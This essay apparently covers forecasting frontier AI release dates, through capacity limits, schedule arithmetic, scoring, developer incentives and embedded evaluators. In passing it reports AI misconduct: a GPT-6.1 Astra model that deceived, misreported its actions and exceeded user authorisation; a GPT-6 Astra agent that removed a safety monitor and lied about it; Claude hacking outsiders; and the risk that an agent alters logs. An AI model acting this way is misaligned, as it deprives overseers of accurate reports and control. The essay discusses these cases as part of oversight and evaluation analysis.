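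The machines may not be interchangeable, however. Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that training, high-volume serving and agents that run continuously need different chips, software and networks. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training. OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. These systems could free Nvidia chips for training, but OpenAI could not switch the Jalapeño systems themselves to training when it needed to finish a model.

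Software improvements can sometimes free capacity faster than new hardware can add it. SemiAnalysis reports a hundredfold improvement in serving performance for DeepSeek-V4 within 26 days of its release. Early serving software can be very inefficient, but a developer that has used a model internally for months has probably already made the easiest improvements. Adapting a model to a new type of chip takes longer. OpenAI needed up to two months to get three open-weight models running well on the Jalapeño chip, even with Astra's help.

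The last option in the table is distillation, which produces a smaller model. The smaller model needs less memory and computing for each token, but it is a different model, so the developer has to repeat the testing. A forecaster who expects distillation should make two forecasts, one for the original model and one for the smaller one.

### Capacity, safety and regional limits

Outsiders often cannot tell whether safety or capacity is delaying a release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's abilities as its reason for withholding the model. But according to WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, a leaked Anthropic draft also described Mythos as very expensive to run and said the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also tested its new classifiers extensively against jailbreaks before releasing Fable 5.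 The efficiency work and the safety testing were probably both necessary, in which case the slower one would have determined the release date.

Capacity in one region may not help customers in another. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that Astra had no EU data zone, an arrangement for handling customers' data within Europe. A European company that requires one could not use Astra even if OpenAI had spare capacity elsewhere.

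Even very large customers can run into limits. In June 2026, Google reportedly restricted Meta's access to its Gemini models because it lacked capacity, delaying some of Meta's projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*).

Chinese developers have had more severe shortages, partly because of American export controls. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In October it apologised for restricting use of Kimi K3.1 Pro and for the model using up customers' quotas unnecessarily (CNA, *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*). The company then shortened the model's answers and reduced how often it delegated work to other agents.

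Changes like these save tokens, but they can make a model less capable. If Heron solves 61% of a set of tasks with 16 million tokens per task, but customers can afford only 1 million, they will not get the performance the evaluator measured.

A shortage can also delay a model before it is finished. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot, which rents much of its computing abroad, might not release Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. If it loses overseas access entirely, the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least twelve.

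### Two measures of national capacity

Governments may want to run a new model at short notice, for example to defend against a cyberattack. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), proposes two measures of how well a country could do this. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online.

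They propose the second measure because a country with many chips spread among private companies might respond more slowly than a rival with fewer chips but closer links between its computing and its military. They do not explain how to calculate either measure.

To calculate National Inference Compute, a government would have to count the working accelerators of each type, check that there is enough electricity to run them all, and find their throughput on a named model at a named speed. A count of chips is not enough, because the total also depends on how many of them can serve the model and how fast. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics chips dedicated to AI. If 60% of five million could serve the chosen model at 1,000 tokens a second each, the total would be 3 billion tokens a second. At 200 tokens a second each, it would be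 600 million. The 60% and both throughput figures are invented for illustration.

The government would also have to decide whose chips to count. Moonshot is a Chinese company, but the machines it rents are in other countries, whose governments could cut off access. Chips being used to train models are also hard to classify, because they add nothing to current output but could be available in an emergency.

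Tokens are also an imperfect unit. Friar writes that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding agents while using 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. A country that used Sol could do the same work with less than half the output tokens, so a ranking by tokens could put the wrong country first. Counting completed tasks would be fairer, but governments would first have to agree on the tasks.

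An estimate of Compute Mobilization Latency has to specify how much capacity is being mobilized. Suppose a government can bring 5,000 of its own accelerators online in two days and 100,000 commercial ones in six weeks. It wants ten million public employees to use Heron, with the same demand as in the serving calculation. If each accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second, the government needs 4,630 accelerators and can start in two days. If each generates 200, it needs 23,150 and has to wait six weeks for the commercial ones.

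To estimate those times, officials would need to know how long it takes to obtain legal authority or sign contracts, move existing customers elsewhere, install the weights securely and find qualified operators. Some of these steps can overlap. An exercise with real machines would give a more reliable figure than a survey of data-centre owners, who may not know how quickly they could clear their systems.

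Preparation can remove much of the delay. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. He called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators that the government could use when needed, and compared it to the national oil reserve. OpenAI supplies models to the government, so it would probably benefit from the spending.

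Lehane's example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. But the laboratory announcement he cites is dated 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public.

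## Combining the evidence into a range of dates

A forecaster can predict a release date by looking at how long similar models took, or by listing the remaining steps, including any wait for computing capacity, and estimating when the last one will finish. The list of steps is specific to the model, but people who forecast from plans are usually too optimistic, so it is worth using both methods.

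### The critical path

When steps run side by side, the release date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Best Practice 6*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates this with finishing the inside of a house. Builders spend six working days on the floors, two on the kitchen cabinets and three on the plumbing fixtures, so the work takes at least 11 working days. Fitting the laundry cabinets takes one day and can be done during the two days of kitchen work, so it can start a day late without delaying the house. A day's delay to the kitchen cabinets would delay the whole job.

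GAO warns that a mundane step such as staff training can be on the critical path, while an important one may not be. News coverage of an AI release might focus on a government review when the company is waiting for a filter to be fixed. The critical path also changes as steps finish early or late, so the forecaster has to work it out again each time.

### Two parallel tasks and a review

Suppose a developer has built a model called Egret. On 4 January 2027, outside testers start work on it and engineers start building its safeguards. Each task is equally likely to take four or eight weeks. When both are finished, a two-week review begins, after which the developer releases Egret.

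Each task takes six weeks on average, so it is tempting to add the two-week review and forecast eight weeks. But the review has to wait for the slower task. If the tasks are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| Outside testing | Safeguards | Release after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 1/4 |
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 1/4 |
| 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 1/4 |
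| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 1/4 |

Release comes after six weeks with probability 1/4 and after ten weeks with probability 3/4, so the mean is nine weeks.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes the same problem in ordinary projects. If two parallel tasks each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. With three tasks, it is 22%. PERT is a popular planning method based on optimistic, likely and pessimistic estimates for each task. *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using it on any schedule with parallel paths, because it underestimates the risk of delay.

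A table of cases becomes unmanageable with more steps and more possible durations. GAO recommends a Monte Carlo simulation instead. For each step, a computer picks a random duration from the forecaster's estimates. It then works out the finishing date and repeats the process thousands of times. For Egret, about a quarter of the runs would end after six weeks.

The answer changes if both tasks depend on the same cause. Suppose each takes eight weeks if Egret has a serious fault and four weeks if it does not. The tasks then finish together, and there is a 50% chance of release after six weeks and a 50% chance of release after ten. The mean time to release falls to eight weeks, although neither task is faster on average.

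In practice, the steps before deployment are often partly linked. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the Hugging Face break-in alone led OpenAI to pause some of Astra's training and to strengthen network isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements. A simulation that treated these delays as unrelated would leave out the chance that one incident affects them all.

### Adding the chance of an indefinite hold

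The developer might also finish every step and still decide not to release the model. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also went beyond what users had authorised without checking back.

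Suppose there is a 20% chance that Egret's developer will hold it back indefinitely, whatever happens in the two tasks. If the tasks are independent, the forecast is:

| Outcome | Probability on 4 January | Probability if Egret is still unreleased after week 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 6 weeks (15 February) | 20% | 0% |
| Release after 10 weeks (15 March) | 60% | 75% |
| Held back indefinitely | 20% | 25% |

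Release within ten weeks is 80% likely. Because an indefinite hold has no defined length, the forecaster can no longer give a mean and should instead give the probability of release by each date.

If week 7 passes without a release, the six-week outcome is no longer possible. The other two outcomes had a combined probability of 80%, so the chance that the developer is holding Egret back rises from 20% to 20/80, or 25%. If both tasks depended on one cause, the six-week outcome would have had a 40% probability at the start, and the chance of a hold would rise to 20/60, or 33%.

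News about the steps can change the forecast sooner. If the steps are independent and the testers finish after four weeks, with no news about the safeguards, the chance of release within six weeks rises from 20% to 40%.

If Egret is still unreleased after week 10, the calculation gives a 100% chance of a hold. That is too high, because it is at least as likely that the plan left out a step or that a step took longer than eight weeks.

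### Why plans are usually too optimistic

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. Participants pictured how the plan would unfold instead of remembering how earlier tasks had gone, and they explained past delays in ways that made them seem irrelevant.

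In one study, students expected to need 33.9 days on average to finish a thesis but took 55.5, according to Changing Minds' *planning fallacy*. *Planning Fallacy* describes Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had usually finished similar work one day before the deadline, so they already had the information they needed for an accurate forecast. *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found the same bias in personal and work-related tasks.

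These results do not give a correction factor for AI releases, so it would be better to compare the developer's past plans with what happened. The students' theses took 64% longer than planned, but a student writing alone is very different from a company that launches several models a year. Changing Minds suggests at least doubling a first estimate, which would be far too much for a company that usually keeps to its dates.

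A developer's release plans can slip repeatedly. In 2025 OpenAI postponed for a second time the release of its first open model in years, to allow more safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Outsiders may be less prone to the planning fallacy because the plan is not theirs, but if they adopt the developer's timetable, their estimate will be just as optimistic.

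Past lags already include the delays that planners forget. *The outside view* is the method of starting with the outcomes of similar cases and adjusting cautiously for anything unusual about the present one. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how a comparison with other teams predicted the outcome of one of his own projects with remarkable accuracy, but he calls that a fluke. He argues only that well-chosen comparisons show roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that a plan-based forecast is far off.

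*The outside view* cites research on private equity in which forecasts based on a broad class of cases did better than forecasts based on a few familiar analogies. Someone forecasting an AI model's deployment has only two or three usable lags per developer, which is closer to a few analogies than to a broad class.

### Joining the two forecasts

Planners can use both kinds of evidence. The American Planning Association recommends forecasts from comparable projects in addition to traditional methods, not in place of them, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. To join the two, a forecaster first has to express them in the same form, with the same starting point, the same kind of release and a probability for each date. A weighted average then gives:

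> P(release by t) = w × P(by t, from the steps) + (1 − w) × P(by t, from past lags)

Here w is the weight on the remaining steps, between 0 and 1. Suppose the developer's past lags suggest that Egret will take longer than its plan implies. With equal weights, the result is:

| Release by | From past lags | From remaining steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February (6 weeks) | 10% | 20% | 15% |
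| 15 March (10 weeks) | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 26 April (16 weeks) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The combined forecast is also more sensible if Egret is late. If Egret is still unreleased after 15 March, a forecast from the list of steps alone gives no chance of a release, but the combined forecast gives a 43% chance (15/35) of one by 26 April.

Past lags should get more weight early on, when many steps remain and each could go wrong, or when outsiders can't see the steps. They are also more useful if the developer has recently released several similar models under the same rules. The list of steps should get more weight near the end, when one or two remain, or when a change has made old cases misleading. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been slowing work on models after Astra "as needed" to allow time for safety, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra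 Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). Estimates based on lags from before that change would probably be too early for those models.

If the two forecasts are far apart, the forecaster should find out why before averaging them. Suppose past lags suggest a release in 24 weeks and the remaining steps suggest two weeks. The average is 13 weeks, which neither forecast supports. The past lags may start at the end of pretraining, while the list of steps starts today. The list may omit legal clearance, or the past cases may include a model that the developer held back for a reason that does not apply here. Correcting a mistake like this may remove most of the disagreement.

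Sometimes two forecasts really do conflict, and one should be used alone instead of being averaged with the other. In late September 2026, OpenAI's record of frequent releases and its October plan both suggested that GPT-6.1 Astra would soon be out. An employee who had seen the results on deception had good reason to expect otherwise, and averaging in the lags of models that had passed would not have improved that employee's forecast.

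### Expected time and minimum time

The combined forecast for Egret gives the expected time. The minimum time needs a separate calculation.

According to GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, managers can speed up a project by adding people or equipment, running normally sequential steps in parallel, or reducing the scope of the work. Adding less experienced workers may lower the quality of the work, and running steps in parallel can introduce new risks. Only changes to the critical path make the project finish earlier.

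Suppose Egret's developer cuts outside testing to two weeks and finishes the safeguards in three weeks by adding engineers and blocking more requests than it would like. If managers also review the evidence as it arrives and need only two more days at the end, Egret could be ready after 23 days, on 27 January.

Suppose the machines to serve Egret's users will not be ready until week 5. This did not matter in the original plan, which allowed no release before six weeks. In the hurried plan, the wait for machines becomes the critical path, so the minimum time is five weeks and the earliest release is 8 February. To release on 27 January, the developer would have to move machines from other work. The minimum leaves out the 20% chance that the developer chooses to hold Egret back, but it would have to allow for any fault that engineers could not fix in three weeks.

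What changes under pressure depends on who is in a hurry:

| Step | A rival releases a similar model | A government urgently wants the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The developer may shorten it | Officials may add their own tests |
| Safeguards | The developer may start with stricter filters | Vetted staff may need fewer restrictions, but also secure access |
| Retraining after a failure | Little changes, because the new checkpoint still needs tests | Little changes, for the same reason |
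| Final decision | Executives can decide in a day | Officials also have to agree on terms and rules for use |
| Computing capacity | The developer needs enough for the public | The developer may need enough for only a few agencies |

A rival's launch seems to have hurried OpenAI in December 2025. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red", which delayed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant. According to Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, he encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT and set up a daily call for those in charge of improving it. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December, but the model came out on the 11th.

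If OpenAI had planned the launch for December, it came at most about three weeks early. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that business customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the code red helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. The case is evidence that competition can shorten the last steps before release, but not that a developer can build and test a model in a few days.

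A rival's release can also make an indefinite hold less likely. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that if a competitor has already released a similar model, Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy no longer commits the company to stop developing a potentially dangerous one. If a rival's launch cut the chance of a hold on Egret from 20% to 10%, the estimate based on the steps alone would be a 90% chance of release within ten weeks.

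Government demand for a model does not guarantee that agencies will get it quickly. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, a White House official emailed federal departments that his office was setting up protections so that agencies could use the model. The email gave no timetable, according to the Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA, the government's cyberdefence agency, got full access only in about the second week of June. That was about eight weeks after the email, and the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

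The model and the machines to run it were ready all that time, so training and capacity probably weren't the main obstacles. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and a government on better terms with a developer might move faster. Even so, setting the minimum time for government use at a few days would require strong evidence, such as a signed contract and a secure system that already works.

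Governments can also slow a release. At the US government's request, GPT-5.6 went first to partners in a limited preview, and the public got it 13 days later, on 9 July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

The expected time should account for the chance that the developer hurries. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a rival's launch makes Egret's developer hurry, and that release within six weeks would then be 80% likely. The chance of release by 15 February rises from 15% to about 31%. The minimum time does not change, because it is already based on the developer hurrying.

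### Recording and scoring the forecast

A forecaster should write down the probabilities before the outcome is known, along with the date, the exact question, the evidence and the weight given to each method. The forecaster should also date each later update and keep the original, because a forecast is much easier to make the day before a launch than ten weeks earlier. Comparisons between forecasters are fairest at fixed times, such as the start and week 7.

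The wording of the question matters as much as the probabilities. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Two people who had bet on whether OpenAI would "cancel" the model could both claim to have won. If they had instead bet on whether customers would have access by 31 October, they could settle the bet without deciding whether the model had been delayed or cancelled. GPT-6.2 Astra would count only if it met the question's rule on later versions of the same model.

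A developer can also withdraw a model after releasing it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but disabled it for all users after a US export control order on 12 June, and that the government lifted the restrictions around the start of July. A forecast that Anthropic would release Fable 5 by 20 June would therefore have been correct, even though the public couldn't use the model on that date.

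The Brier score measures how close the probabilities came to what happened:

> Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.20.

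For Egret, the forecaster can score the probabilities for all three dates and average them. The results depend on when the release comes:

| Forecast | Score if release is on 15 March | Score if release is on 12 April |
|---|---|---|
| Past lags | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Remaining steps | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Combined | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The forecast from the list of steps scores best of the three if the plan stays on schedule and worst if it slips by four weeks. The combined forecast never scores best in this example, but an equal-weight average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of their scores. That makes it a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which method to trust.

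One release can't show which method is better, and even a year of releases may not. Suppose a forecaster makes five independent forecasts of 80% in a year. If the true chance is 80% each time, three or fewer of the events will still happen in about 26% of such years, which can make a good forecaster look bad. If the true chance is only 60%, at least four will happen in about 34% of years, so an overconfident forecaster can look good.

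Scoring several dates for each model gives more detail but not many more independent cases, since one long delay can make every forecast for that model inaccurate. Pooling forecasts across developers and years helps more, as does comparing each score with that of a simple rule, such as always using the developer's past lags. A forecaster can also check the reasoning behind a forecast, since a correct date may be partly luck. For example, someone might correctly predict a ten-week wait but attribute it to safeguards when the developer was waiting for chips.

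Estimates of minimum times are even harder to score because developers seldom hurry as much as they could. If Egret comes out after ten weeks at the normal pace, an estimated minimum of 23 days may still have been correct, but a release after 15 days would show that the estimate was too long.

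## How developers can skew the estimate and what outsiders can check

Much of the evidence in a release forecast comes from the developer, including checkpoint dates, many of the test scores and any news about the steps left before release. A developer that would benefit from a wrong estimate can skew it by choosing what to reveal, often without saying anything false. Its internal records would usually expose this, but few outsiders have a right to see them.

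### Why a developer might want a wrong estimate

A developer may want a model to look close to release because investors pay for future products, and customers who expect a better model next month are less likely to sign a contract with a rival. It can also help in bargaining, since a government will probably offer more for early access to a model that seems weeks from launch than to a research prototype.

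A developer may want regulators to think its model is far from release, because they have less reason to act quickly on a distant product. It may want rivals to think so too, because they may not hurry if they believe they have six months. If the industry agrees on a limit to capability, a company close to the limit also gains by seeming further from it.

Anthropic had both kinds of incentive in autumn 2026, when it was selling shares to the public and calling for slower AI progress. Its filing for the share sale stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors therefore had no reason to treat Amodei's September essay as a release plan. His November essay did describe the company's plans, including the delay to pretraining. He said Anthropic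 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The more likely a company would be to make a statement if it were false, the less that statement should change a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Heron's developer is planning a spring launch, and the developer says it has no such plan. A developer without a plan would always say this. If a developer with a secret plan would say it 40% of the time, the chance of a plan falls only to 29%. If the threat of lawsuits from investors cuts that 40% to 5%, the chance of a plan falls to about 5%.

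### Six ways to shift an estimate

| Method | Effect on the estimate | What outsiders might notice | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a weaker checkpoint | The model looks less capable | The released model does much better than the tested one | Checkpoint identifiers and test dates |
| Starting the clock late | Past lags look shorter | Staff mention using the model before the official start | Training logs and staff access logs |
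| Renaming a model | A withheld model seems abandoned, or an old one seems new | Two models make the same unusual mistakes | Records of which checkpoint each product came from |
| Splitting a release into small steps | The release can seem early or late | Customers get access long before or after the announcement | Serving allocations and internal launch plans |
| Under-eliciting | The model looks less capable | Scores jump soon after outsiders get access | Complete test logs, including token limits |
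| Publishing only chosen measures | The model can look better or worse | A familiar test disappears from the company's reports | The original test plan and interviews with staff |

Suppose Heron's developer gives evaluators a checkpoint from 20 March instead of the much better one it finished in April. The evaluators correctly report that the model they tested is mediocre. An inspector could detect the switch by comparing the tested model's hash, a short code calculated from its file, with the released model's. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Harmless last-minute training also changes it, so a mismatch does not prove deception. The inspector would need the training log to see what happened between the two versions.

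According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), each of the four companies METR assessed in early 2026 confirmed that it had shared its best internal models. METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. A written confirmation is weaker evidence than a log, but a company that signs a false confirmation cannot easily blame a misunderstanding.

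Heron's developer could look quick without giving a false date by counting only from the last test the model passed. The date when staff first sent the model a request would show how long it had been in use. Similarly, Anthropic's plans from before November would show when it originally meant to start pretraining its next model. The lack of a public plan is a reason to ask for one, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic invented the delay.

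Names can hide how models are related. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but a less open developer could announce that it had abandoned a model and then sell a lightly retrained version under another name. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the version numbers alone don't show how much the two have in common.

A developer can also release a model to so many "selected" customers that the public launch hardly matters. To look fast, it could date the release from when the first partner got access. If a law restricted general releases, it could deny that one had happened. The number of accelerators is harder to explain away. If Heron's developer assigns 50 accelerators to Heron in May and 4,630 by the end of June, it is probably preparing for millions of users, whatever it calls the release.

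The developer could understate Heron's programming ability by reporting the 41% it scored with a basic scaffold and 1 million tokens, although more effort raises the score to 62%. The test log would show whether the developer stopped early or got the higher score and left it out. Leaving out a known result is much stronger evidence of intent than stopping early. A jump in scores after launch is weak evidence of intent, because users often discover techniques that the developer missed.

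A developer can mislead people just as much by choosing what to publish. OpenAI would have done so if it had reported only its pretraining loss between 2023 and 2025. A developer can also test many checkpoints and report only the one that passes. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one of ten checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This assumes the results are independent, so the chance would be lower if the checkpoints were similar. Readers still need to know how many attempts the developer made before the pass.

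Company records can also be wrong without any employee intending it. In October 2026, OpenAI said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). An agent with enough access might also change a log. As a precaution, the developer could send a regulator a hash of each month's logs. The hash would not reveal what the logs contain, but the regulator could later use it to check whether they had changed since.

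### Documented conduct and suspicion

The best-documented problems concern control over information, and there is less evidence that companies have deliberately misstated when a model could come out.

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first gave them incomplete transcripts of the agents' activity. They received a fuller set only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The gaps do not show that OpenAI was hiding anything, and the investigators praised the access they eventually received. The case gives evaluators good reason to check that records are complete before relying on them.

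The same article carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract is firmer evidence than the account of the talks, though Reuters notes that such terms are normal in the technology industry.

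A company may also revise its first account of an event. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays how Nathan Calvin, who follows AI policy, criticized a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back that explanation. A forecaster who had removed "alignment problems" from the list of remaining steps because of the letter would have had to put them back.

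Other claims are still suspicions or allegations. Calvin strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's autumn report on Anthropic contains figures comparable to OpenAI's pretraining losses, but says he has no private information. Even if he is right, securities law could explain why Anthropic has not published the figures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If a court accepts that number, forecasters should allow more time for OpenAI's future safety work than its earlier announcements suggested.

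### When a measure becomes a limit

A measurement becomes less reliable when a company can gain by changing it. Suppose developers adopt Pachocki's proposal and set the first limit at a pretraining loss of 0.70. A developer that stops a training run at 0.701 has obeyed the rule, but it can still make the model more capable with reasoning training, which does not lower the loss.

The developer can also save the checkpoint and resume training later. If six more days of pretraining would bring the loss down to 0.69, the stronger base model could be ready six days after the industry lifted the limit. Outsiders would see that the company had stopped at the limit, but its minimum time to a better product would be very short. They could detect this from the training log if it recorded how long the developer originally planned the run to last.

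With figures for many models, outsiders could look for bunching, an unusual number of results just on the permitted side of a limit. If 20 models had losses spread evenly between 0.68 and 0.72, about five would fall between 0.70 and 0.71. If 12 fell there and none fell below 0.70, the 0.70 limit would probably be affecting the results. Outsiders couldn't tell from the bunching alone whether developers had stopped training, as the rule requires, or found a way to worsen the score without weakening the model.

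Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Amodei wants a law that would bar developers from using a powerful new model in research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would end on 30 April if it began when Heron's pretraining ended on 1 March, but on 30 June if it began when the finished checkpoint passed its last test on 1 May. A developer would prefer the earlier start and could keep improving the model while it waited, so the law would have to specify which checkpoint starts the waiting period.

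*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. A rule based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, can quickly go out of date. Powerful systems also combine several models with other software, so each model could fall below a regulatory threshold even if the whole system should be covered. Renaming or splitting a model would not help a company escape a rule that applied to the company itself, but regulators would still need to know which models to ask about.

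In June 2026, Anthropic proposed combining the two approaches. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic wanted the government to review these criteria at least annually and eventually base them on capabilities, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

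### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company have a team of them to check whether it followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", The Indian Express reported. Altman promised a similar programme at OpenAI.

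On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share architectural details when they matter enough. Without those details, METR might struggle to calculate how many machines a model would need to serve the public.

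Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

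This kind of access can give forecasters the start dates they usually lack, such as the months when Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training. An evaluator who also saw launch plans and how machines were allocated could tell whether Anthropic had abandoned a model or was waiting for accelerators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms, as thezvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with METR's terms at Anthropic.

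| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not given | No access to model architecture or customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | The first phase covers only that run |
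| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not given | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms matter to forecasters because they restrict what Apollo can publish. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a withheld model would launch in March, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. In a follow-up planned for early 2027, OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

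### Independence and goodwill

thezvi welcomed the four assessments but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that nobody has access to OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to interview employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Interviews matter because employees can point out problems that an evaluator would not think to look for in a log.

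OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, but an employee with bad news may be reluctant to talk if the company knows about the conversation. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. thezvi thinks the firings could discourage others from speaking, whether or not they were justified.

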